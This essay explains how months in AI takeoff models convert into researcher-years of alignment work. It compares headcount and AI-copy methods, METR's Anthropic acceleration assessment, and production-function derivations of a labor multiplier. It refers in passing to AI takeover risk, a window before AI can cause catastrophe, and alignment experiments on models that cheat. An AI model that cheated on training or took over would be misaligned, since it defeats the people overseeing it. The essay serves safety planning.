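# Converting the months in AI takeoff models into alignment research labor

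## The quantities in the conversion

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how AI progress speeds up once AI does much of AI research. Forecasters use such models to estimate how many months will pass between one level of AI ability and the next. Those months matter to people who hope AI will help solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems, including ones far more capable than any human, to behave as intended. If AI can do useful alignment research for a while before it becomes dangerous, it might get a good deal done in that time. Estimating how much requires converting the months a model gives, say 18, into an amount of alignment research.

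Converting eighteen months into an amount of research work requires a rate of work. The usual unit is the researcher-year, which is the work one competent human researcher does in a year without AI help. The conversion involves several quantities that are easy to mix up, partly because people call most of them "the speedup".

### Research, progress and labor

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that behave as intended. In an essay on automating this work, Carlsmith divides it into two kinds. Empirical alignment research uses experiments, such as looking inside a model for the mechanisms behind its behavior or testing whether a training method reduces its cheating. Conceptual alignment research includes threat models, safety arguments and overall strategies, where people rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing. Capabilities research is work to make AI systems better at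 tasks, for instance through better algorithms or training data.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts both alignment and capabilities research as AI R&D, and much of the daily work in the two fields is similar. In both, researchers come up with ideas, code experiments, run them and analyze the results. This similarity is the main reason to think that a takeoff model's numbers, which describe capabilities research, have any bearing on alignment.

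The window is the period when AI is useful for alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith describes a similar "sweet spot" in which AIs produce a lot of valuable safety work but cannot yet do catastrophic harm. The conversion uses only the window's length, such as the 18 months above.

Takeoff models often track capabilities through effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) times software efficiency (how much capability developers get from each unit of that calculation). A company that triples its training compute and doubles its software efficiency has six times the effective compute. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) concentrates on software efficiency because its feedback loop is faster. Developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach production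 at scale.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities, or the software behind them, improve because AI helps with the research. To define theirs, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the leading AI project with the same project under a ban on using AI to speed up its algorithmic work. If the project makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks under the ban, the multiplier is 5. This figure covers only software. A figure for capabilities as a whole would be lower in the same situation, because training compute also contributes to capabilities and keeps growing at its old pace. A claim that AI has "doubled the pace of progress" could therefore refer to software alone or to capabilities as a whole.

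The labor multiplier is how many times more research work each human researcher gets done with AI, before other inputs such as compute limit the result. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, calls it "serial researcher uplift" and distinguishes it from the speedup of R&D as a whole. The labor multiplier is normally larger because testing ideas takes compute. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish. Using a progress multiplier, which measures the overall speedup, in place of a labor multiplier therefore undercounts the labor.

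Takeoff models tie these multipliers to milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, uses three that recur in estimates of alignment labor:

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI project's coding, so that the project could replace its entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of AI R&D, including the choice of what to try next, and makes human researchers unnecessary for it.
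- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

Serial speed and parallel copies describe the AI workforce. Serial speed is how fast one AI worker gets through steps that must come one after another. Parallel copies are instances of the same model working at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast uses both to define a "superhuman coder", a forerunner of the Automated Coder. With 5% of its compute, an AI company must be able to run 30 coding agents for every human researcher it employs, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

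Multiplying the two figures gives 900 top coders' worth of output per human researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland do not use that number. They guess that coding would go about 100 times faster and algorithmic progress overall only about 5 times faster, because people would still be waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to run next. They admit that both speedups are judgment calls, but the differences between 900, 100 and 5 show roughly how much the meaning of "a hundred times faster" depends on which quantity is being measured.

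### Two routes to an estimate

The headcount route starts from the people who do alignment research now and asks how much more they get done with AI:

**researcher-years = human alignment researchers × labor multiplier × length of the window in years**

The copy route leaves the humans out and starts from the AI workforce:

**researcher-years = AI copies working on alignment × human researchers each copy replaces × length of the window in years**

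If the multiplier or the number of copies changes during the window, as every takeoff model predicts, the product becomes a sum of products over shorter periods.

For the headcount route, the latest published count comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of March 18, 2026. Olson roughly estimates that 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI accounts for around 200 of the 373, and xAI for two or three.

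The figure errs in both directions as a count of alignment researchers. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, points out that nobody has defined what "safety" covers here, and safety staff at an AI company may well include people who work on misuse or on harm to users' mental health. The count also leaves out nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which employ several hundred more technical researchers. The starting number might be anywhere from a few hundred to about a thousand.

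That uncertainty matters less than the uncertainty in the labor multiplier. Without AI help, Olson's 373 people would do about 560 researcher-years of work in 18 months. Kwa's central estimate of the multiplier at Anthropic, made in July 2026 and covering only the effect of coding agents, is about 2.5, which would raise the total to 1,400 researcher-years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to suggest that Anthropic's multiplier may be about 10, which would raise the total to 5,600. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. Some of the gap between the two estimates may reflect real change over four months, and some comes from differences in method.

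Neither estimate is specific to alignment researchers, which makes the labor multiplier the most contested part of the headcount route. People who use this route usually borrow a multiplier from AI R&D in general. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. They suggest that companies find out through regular staff surveys that compare, for example, the safety team with the team that trains new base models.

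Surveys also have to choose what to ask about. In a survey of AI use published in May 2026, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed (how much less time tasks take) from gains in value (how much more the work is worth to the respondent, the team or its leadership). Speed figures tend to be high because people with AI take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that nobody would have bothered with before, and a large speedup on such a task adds little to research. Kwa's examples from within METR include a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. The conversion needs the value figure, which METR acknowledges is harder for respondents to judge.

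Kwa's estimate shows that the labor multiplier can be much smaller than the increase in code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model of production gives a labor multiplier equal to the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may speed up routine code more than the code that matters most, and AI-written code may be wordier. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI.

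The copy route does not use the human headcount. Lukas Finnveden published an early count of this kind in 2023. In principle, the number of copies working on alignment is the compute available for running AI, divided by the compute that one copy needs, multiplied by the share that the company gives to alignment. The company's leadership decides that share, which is hard to forecast but clearly defined.

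The contested step is the exchange rate, meaning the number of human researchers each AI copy replaces. A copy may work faster than a human and around the clock, but it may also be worse at the most important part of the job. For example, 10,000 copies working on alignment for 18 months would supply 1,500 researcher-years if each replaces a tenth of a researcher, and 150,000 if each replaces ten. The conversion also needs a parallel discount, because N workers side by side achieve less than one worker N times as fast. They duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results.

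Adding the results of the two routes together would count the work of agents directed by human researchers twice, once in the researchers' labor multiplier and again as copies. Which route is more natural depends on the stage that AI has reached. Around the Automated Coder milestone, humans still choose the research directions, so it makes sense to ask how much more each of them achieves. After the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the headcount route starts to give odd results. For example, it would give zero for a lab that had handed all its alignment research to AI and kept no human researchers.

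### Why the researcher-year is an awkward unit

Researcher-years measure the total amount of work, regardless of how many people do it or how long each of them works. A hundred people working for one year and one person working for a hundred years both come to a hundred researcher-years, but the one person could take a line of thought through many more steps, each depending on the last. Cotra makes the same point about the labor multiplier. She writes that a multiplier of 10 is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside than like each researcher becoming a team of ten, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that much acceleration by hiring any number of people. A total that comes from faster workers is therefore worth more than the same total from more workers.

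The unit also assumes that AI workers have roughly the same mix of talents as human researchers, which so far they do not. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementing experiments well before it masters choosing them, because practice problems for coding are plentiful and code is easier to grade than a choice of research direction. An AI at that stage might supply thousands of researcher-years of programming but hardly any of research judgment, so a project that needed both would soon run short of judgment. A lab can hire people with different strengths, but copies of one model start with the same strengths and blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the superhuman coder seems to account for this problem, since it requires enough diversity of expertise to match several top coders with complementary skills.

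The unit fails differently at the upper end. If an AI has ideas that no competent researcher would have in any number of years, its contribution can't be measured in researcher-years. A more basic problem in conceptual alignment research is that experts disagree about what good work looks like. Carlsmith asks whose judgment should decide that an AI has reached the level of a top human expert in alignment. Without some agreement on that, "the work one competent researcher does in a year" is not a fixed quantity even for humans.

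Finally, some results may be out of reach no matter how many hours go into research. Carlsmith lists this among the ways automated alignment research could fail: it is possible that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough, even if the experts used it to build somewhat better AI researchers and continued the work with them. He sets this case aside for most of the essay and thinks that automating alignment research has a real chance of working. But if no amount of such research is enough, neither 1,500 nor 150,000 researcher-years of it would solve the problem.

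## From faster AI progress to faster research labor

The labor multiplier is larger than the progress multiplier in a takeoff model, because progress also depends on compute for training runs and experiments. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The easiest mistake in the conversion is to treat the two multipliers as equal and count each researcher as two.

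A labor multiplier of 2 raises the 560 unaided researcher-years of Olson's safety staff to 1,120. A multiplier of 6, which is closer to what doubled progress implies, raises them to about 3,400.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment estimating that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list of the material, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's analyses of its speedup and its forecasts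 for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

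The main public measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of an index that merges many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall estimate is "around twice", though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

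METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's numbers were similar. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

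Readers cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though much of it had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted items. Anyone converting progress into labor would want this information, and without it they have to rely on assumptions.

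### Cotra's derivation

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. She starts from doubled capabilities progress and works backwards to research labor.

She first takes out training compute. Effective compute is training compute times software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up to the growth rate of the whole. Suppose that software used to supply two-thirds of progress and training compute one-third. That is the split in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post in which Ryan Greenblatt worked through the same conversion. Call the old pace three units a year, two from software and one from compute. A doubled pace is six units. Compute still supplies one, so software must now supply five instead of two, which is 2.5 times as much. In general:

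**software progress multiplier = 1 + (overall progress multiplier − 1) / software's share of progress**

If software used to supply only half of progress, the answer is 3. Cotra gives a reasonable range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step takes out experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

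**software progress multiplier = (labor multiplier)^a × (compute multiplier)^(1 − a)**

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much labor matters compared with experiment compute. The compute multiplier is the company's experiment compute divided by what it would have had without AI's help. If AI has not changed that amount, the compute multiplier is 1 and drops out, which leaves:

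**labor multiplier = (software progress multiplier)^(1/a)**

Cotra assumes labor and experiment compute are about equally important, so *a* is one half and the labor multiplier is the square of the software progress multiplier. In the worked case, researchers would have to work 6.25 (2.5 squared) times as fast to make software progress 2.5 times as fast with the same experiment compute. Overall progress only doubles, because training compute grows no faster than before. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for software becomes 4 to 9 for labor.

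That is the labor multiplier needed to *start* progressing at double speed. Sustaining that speed takes a larger one, because ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has used up, such as removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data. A company that has moved at double speed for a year has used up more of these gains than it otherwise would have. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growth in compute made up for the rising difficulty. Hiring still grows at about its old pace, so AI has to add more and more labor to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra concludes that the labor multiplier today may be about 10.

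The size of this last adjustment seems reasonable. Going from 6.25 to 10 in the worked case means that a given software improvement now takes about 26% more research effort than it would have at the old pace (√10 ≈ 3.16, and 3.16 / 2.5 ≈ 1.26). That isn't much for a period in which software advanced 2.5 times as fast as before. The adjustment also means that 10 applies to the end of the year, so a total of labor over a longer period has to include the lower values that came before it.

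### How much depends on the exponent

The derivation's weakest assumption is that labor and experiment compute count equally. Redwood Research uses a labor exponent of 0.55 and considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to Cotra's range for software progress, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Labor exponent | Software progress 2x | Software progress 2.5x | Software progress 3x |
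|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Redwood Research) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The same doubling of overall progress could mean that researchers are three times as fast or nearly forty times as fast, depending on the exponent. A low exponent gives a high labor multiplier because, if labor matters little to progress, only a very large increase in labor can explain the progress that METR observed.

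The conversion also magnifies uncertainty in the measurement. With an exponent of one half and software supplying two-thirds of progress, the ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, become labor multipliers of about 3 and 14. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, becomes 2.6. These multipliers apply if AI caused the whole acceleration. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the multiplier in the worked case falls from 6.25 to about 4.8.

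Published conversions differ about as much as the table implies. Redwood Research calculates that doubling overall progress takes a labor multiplier of about 5.3, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around 8. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, an AI model from April 2026, estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain observed at the time. Anthropic staff put that gain at 4x, which implies a multiplier of about 40x. In the worked case, 40x corresponds to a labor exponent of about 0.25, lower than any in the table. Greenblatt is very skeptical of the 40x figure and suspects that Anthropic may have meant a survey answer of 40, which would have no clear relation to labor.

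Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent but gets 3.5x where Greenblatt gets 5.3x, because Kwa's figure is for doubling the speed of R&D, while Greenblatt's is for doubling AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

A more substantive objection concerns the compute multiplier that dropped out of the formula. METR's confidence that compute did not cause the acceleration applies only to *training* compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments as well. On that account, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than 50%. If experiment compute grew in step with labor, the two exponents add up to 1, and software progress of 2.5x needs a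 labor multiplier of only 2.5 instead of 6.25. Tadepalli is reasoning from Anthropic's incentives, though, and data on its spending could overturn the argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the opposite view, that labor growth has accelerated and compute growth has not.

### If labor cannot stand in for compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula has a built-in optimism: with enough labor, any amount of software progress is possible, even if experiment compute never grows. In practice researchers can make up for scarce compute to some extent, for example by running smaller experiments or thinking harder about which ones are worth running. At some point they may run out of ways to do that. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

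**software progress multiplier = [a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s**

Here *L* is the labor multiplier, *K* is the compute multiplier, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input makes up for a shortage of the other. As *s* approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. The further *s* falls below 1, the more the scarcer input limits progress.

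In the worked case, software progress is 2.5x, the weights are equal and compute is unchanged. The required labor multiplier is 6.25 under Cobb-Douglas, but rises to about 8 at an elasticity of 0.8, about 12 at 0.7 and about 40 at 0.6. At 0.5 no amount of labor is enough, because the formula reduces to 2*L*/(*L* + 1). Researchers who are ten times as fast then speed up software progress by 1.8x, and infinitely fast researchers by 2x.

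The worse compute and labor substitute for each other, therefore, the more labor a given amount of observed progress implies, until no amount of labor could explain it. Davidson uses this as evidence against strong bottlenecks. If extra labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress with no extra growth in compute, then compute can't be a bottleneck strong enough to have prevented that. The argument is good, but it depends on most of the acceleration being real and coming from labor. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, software progress is 1.6x, which a labor multiplier of 4 can produce even at an elasticity of 0.5.

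Bottlenecks could also appear later, which Davidson has always found more plausible. Davidson suggests that some algorithms may only prove useful at larger scales of training, so faster researchers would still have to wait for larger computers. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

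The ratio between the progress multiplier and the labor multiplier may therefore change over time. A takeoff model could show progress leveling off because experiments are short of compute, even while each researcher is still getting faster. Calculating the labor multiplier from the progress curve with a fixed formula would miss this additional labor. How much that labor helps alignment depends partly on whether alignment research needs as much compute as capabilities research.

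### What a labor multiplier of 10 means

The 10 in Cotra's estimate stands for faster researchers, not more of them. Redwood Research calls the same idea "serial labor acceleration". A company's serial labor acceleration is the number *X* at which it would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and losing all of it but having its technical staff work *X* hours for every hour that passes, without getting tired.

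Other measures of productivity gain give different numbers for the same company. One is how many times larger the company would have to be, with equally skilled and well-informed new staff, to do as well without AI. This number is higher because extra people help less than extra speed. Another is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which also tends to come out high, like the speed figures in METR's survey. A third is the fraction of work that AI does, but if AI writes 90% of the code, researchers are not necessarily ten times as fast.

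Cotra's figure can go straight into the headcount formula. Working out how many AI copies would achieve the same result takes a parallel discount.

### Self-reports and measured speedups

Anthropic staff say informally that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra notes that this matches her derived figure of 10 well. People have a poor record of judging their own speedup, so the match isn't strong evidence, even though her derivation doesn't use the staff reports.

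The best-known test is METR's trial from early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did tasks with or without AI tools, chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as summarized in METR (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic. The tools have also improved a lot, so the trial is a poor guide to current speedups. It is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports, because the developers were wrong about whether AI helped them at all.

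Anthropic's surveys have drawn criticism for similar reasons. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In a March survey, the median self-reported gain was 4x. Greenblatt's best guess for the real labor multiplier in April was about 1.55, and he thought well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

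If staff still overestimate by the same factor, their 12x would correspond to a labor multiplier of about 4.7. But Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 may have been too low. His own formula converts it to overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast as before, while METR later estimated nearly 2 times for the year from October 2025. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. So the staff may have exaggerated less in the spring than Greenblatt thought, or the labor multiplier may have risen sharply over the summer.

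Controlled trials would settle this better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe problems with METR's follow-up trial, which began in August 2025. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on any one task. The researchers thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but could not say how much more.

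The newest controlled study avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Getting a labor multiplier from this would require multiplying 1.8 by the speedup that Opus 4.6 gives over no AI, which the pilot did not measure. The task also had an unusually clear goal, since a script's speed is easy to measure.

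Kwa's estimate from code output is a different kind of check on Cotra's figure, and the two agree poorly. Its advantage over her derivation is that it hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution. Eightfold code output implies a labor multiplier between about 2.6 and 3.1, whether coding and other research work substitute for each other very poorly or very well. But the estimate does depend on what the code is worth. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy as human-written code, a central estimate that Kwa calls sketchy, the multiplier drops to about 2.

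These figures assume that AI speeds up only coding. Allowing for a 1.3x speedup on everything else raises Kwa's basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. For the multiplier to reach 10, with coding as half the job and code output up eightfold, the other half (the reading, planning and deciding) would have to go 12.5 times as fast. Code output has presumably risen since the spring, but if it has doubled again, the other half would still have to go about 6 times as fast.

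There are reasons to doubt that it has. Anthropic wrote in April that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Bot Mutiny reports that by October, METR still found AI unable to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". On the public evidence, a labor multiplier of 3 to 6 at Anthropic looks easier to defend than 10, though the redacted evidence might change that.

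### Whose labor the estimate describes

Everything in the derivation comes from capabilities research. AECI is built from benchmarks, and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a correct answer. METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. The resulting labor multiplier is an average for the people whose work raised those scores. It includes their programming and their waiting for training runs, in the proportions capabilities research needs.

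The multiplier may be similar for an alignment researcher who spends the day training small models and measuring their behavior. But we can't infer much from the benchmark scores or the lines of code about the multiplier for someone whose work is figuring out whether a safety argument holds.

As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which could have produced a number directly useful for alignment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

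## Counting AI copies as researchers

Counting AI copies starts from a company's chips instead of its staff. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a given stock of chips limits how many they can generate per second. Dividing that limit by the number of tokens an AI needs to match one second of a researcher's work gives the equivalent number of researchers.

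Lukas Finnveden made his count in 2023, when AI could do very little research on its own, and most of his inputs were guesses. The structure of his calculation still works, though, and measurements can now replace some of the guesses.

### Finnveden's calculation

In Finnveden's scenario, a cautious group of AI developers is some months ahead of everyone else. It keeps improving capabilities until the next step would bring a serious risk of AI takeover. It then puts all its effort into alignment until its rivals catch up, so the period of alignment work lasts as long as its lead.

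The group has trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. Those chips could do about 10^21 calculations per second, and Finnveden assumes that half of this capacity does useful work. That much training suits a model with about 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Generating one token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 2.2 × 10^13 in all. Once training is over, the same chips can therefore generate

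**(5 × 10^20) / (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 23 million tokens per second**

which Finnveden rounds to 20 million. The other inputs are:

- 100 tokens achieve as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work.
- The AI produces those 100 tokens in 10 parallel streams of 10 tokens each.
- Each stream runs at 50 tokens per second.
- The AI works 24 hours a day and a human works 8.

A stream processes 10 tokens, the equivalent of one second of human work, in a fifth of a second, so each simulated researcher works five times as fast as a human. Each also works three times as many hours, and so does 15 months of research per calendar month. Finnveden concludes that each month of lead is equivalent to 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

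The inputs produce the 15-month figure but not the figure of 15,000 researchers. Each simulated researcher runs ten streams at 50 tokens per second, or 500 tokens per second in total, so 20 million tokens per second would support 40,000 researchers and 23 million would support 46,000. Both results are roughly three times the published 15,000.

The error seems to come from the working hours. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, 23 million tokens per second supply 230,000 researcher-seconds every second. Finnveden divides this by 15 to get about 15,000 researchers. But the 15 includes a factor of three for working around the clock that the 230,000 doesn't include. Dividing only by the fivefold difference in speed gives 46,000 researchers.

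With the rounded 20 million tokens, a month of lead comes to 600,000 researcher-months, or 50,000 researcher-years. The published figure works out at about 19,000. Olson's 373 safety staff would do 31 researcher-years of unaided work in the same month. The calculation reduces to:

**researcher-years per month = (tokens per second / tokens per researcher-second) × 3 / 12**

The number of streams and the speed of each don't affect the total. They determine whether the work comes from a few fast researchers or many slow ones. If the AI had to produce its 100 tokens in a single stream, the same chips would support 400,000 researchers, each doing only 1.5 months of work per month.

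Finnveden also shows that training a model with more compute leaves enough chips to run more copies of it. Under the scaling rules of the time, a model trained with a thousand times more compute would be only about 32 times larger, so a cluster a thousand times larger could run about 32 times as many copies. Training in four months instead of twelve requires three times as many chips, which brings the increase to about a hundredfold. That raises Finnveden's 15,000 researchers to 1.5 million, or more than 4 million with the correction.

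### How many tokens make a researcher-second

By Finnveden's own account, the figure of 100 tokens was more or less made up. The total falls in proportion as that figure rises:

| Tokens per researcher-second | Researcher-years per month, at 20 million tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 |
| 100 (Finnveden) | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 500 |

Even the bottom row is 16 times the work Olson's 373 people would do in a month. Provided the copies can do the work at all, they would do more of it than the human staff even if Finnveden's guess were a hundred times too low.

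*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, has since estimated the exchange rate in two ways. The first starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 per second. The second uses METR's software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. Finnveden's figure of 100 falls well inside that range.

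The second method is better for this purpose because it compares finished work. But it covers only software tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI notes that AI still can't do many tasks however many tokens it uses, and no exchange rate exists for those tasks. Finnveden had a similar worry and suggested that it might be more realistic to think of AI automating one task at a time, with each task becoming cheap once AI can do it. A company would then soon have more labor than it can use for the automated tasks, and the tasks that still need people would limit how fast it progresses.

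OpenAI's researchers seem to be partway through this process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. This measures running time, and an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

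Large token counts can therefore be misleading. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes OpenAI's CEO as saying that the company's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, that would equal nearly 1,200 full-time researchers, about three times Olson's count for four companies. The figure may be so high partly because such totals often include input, the text that the model reads, and an agent reads the same files and logs over and over. If it reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, the 1,200 researchers shrink to about 45. Converting a token count into labor therefore requires knowing whether the count includes input.

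### The inputs in 2026

Finnveden's figure of 20 million tokens per second now looks small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, or 220 million per second. One reason is that models need much less compute per token than Finnveden expected. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, far fewer than Finnveden's 11 trillion.

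| Input | Finnveden (2023) | More recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 20 to 23 million, on a quarter of the world's AI chips | About 220 million at OpenAI alone, late 2025 |
| Tokens per researcher-second | 100 | 28 to 280, for GPT-5 on software tasks |
| Tokens per second in one stream | 50 | 30 to 60, May 2026 |

At 100 tokens per researcher-second, OpenAI's output would match that of 6.6 million people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI's own median estimate, which combines its two exchange rates, is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They count as workers only for tasks that AI can do.

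Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, the 7 million became about 24 million by late 2026.

The amount of text a model must process at once matters more than a year's growth. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second the world's stock of the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could generate running Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model. The total was 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000, because the chips spend more time moving stored context in and out of memory as the input grows. An alignment agent that works through a large codebase or weeks of experiment logs would tend toward the low end of this range, so an estimate of copies based on short chats could be too high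 by a factor of 40.

Serial speed has changed least. In May, users got about 30 to 35 tokens per second from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 50 to 60 from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to Finnveden's figure of 50. Most of the growth in capacity since 2023 has gone into more copies and better models.

### The share that works on alignment

Finnveden's total is so large partly because the cautious group gives all its compute to alignment. In a company that is still competing, most copies serve customers or work on capabilities instead of alignment research.

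Current figures for safety's share of compute are hard to find. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models in late 2025 and the rest to training and experiments, but the estimate doesn't separate out safety. METR planned a check at Anthropic that would have helped, but the company dropped it. Olson counts 3.4% of the workforce as safety staff. Safety's share of compute might be similar, or it might be quite different, since a small team can run very large experiments.

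The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes legally requiring American companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the rules had proved workable. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

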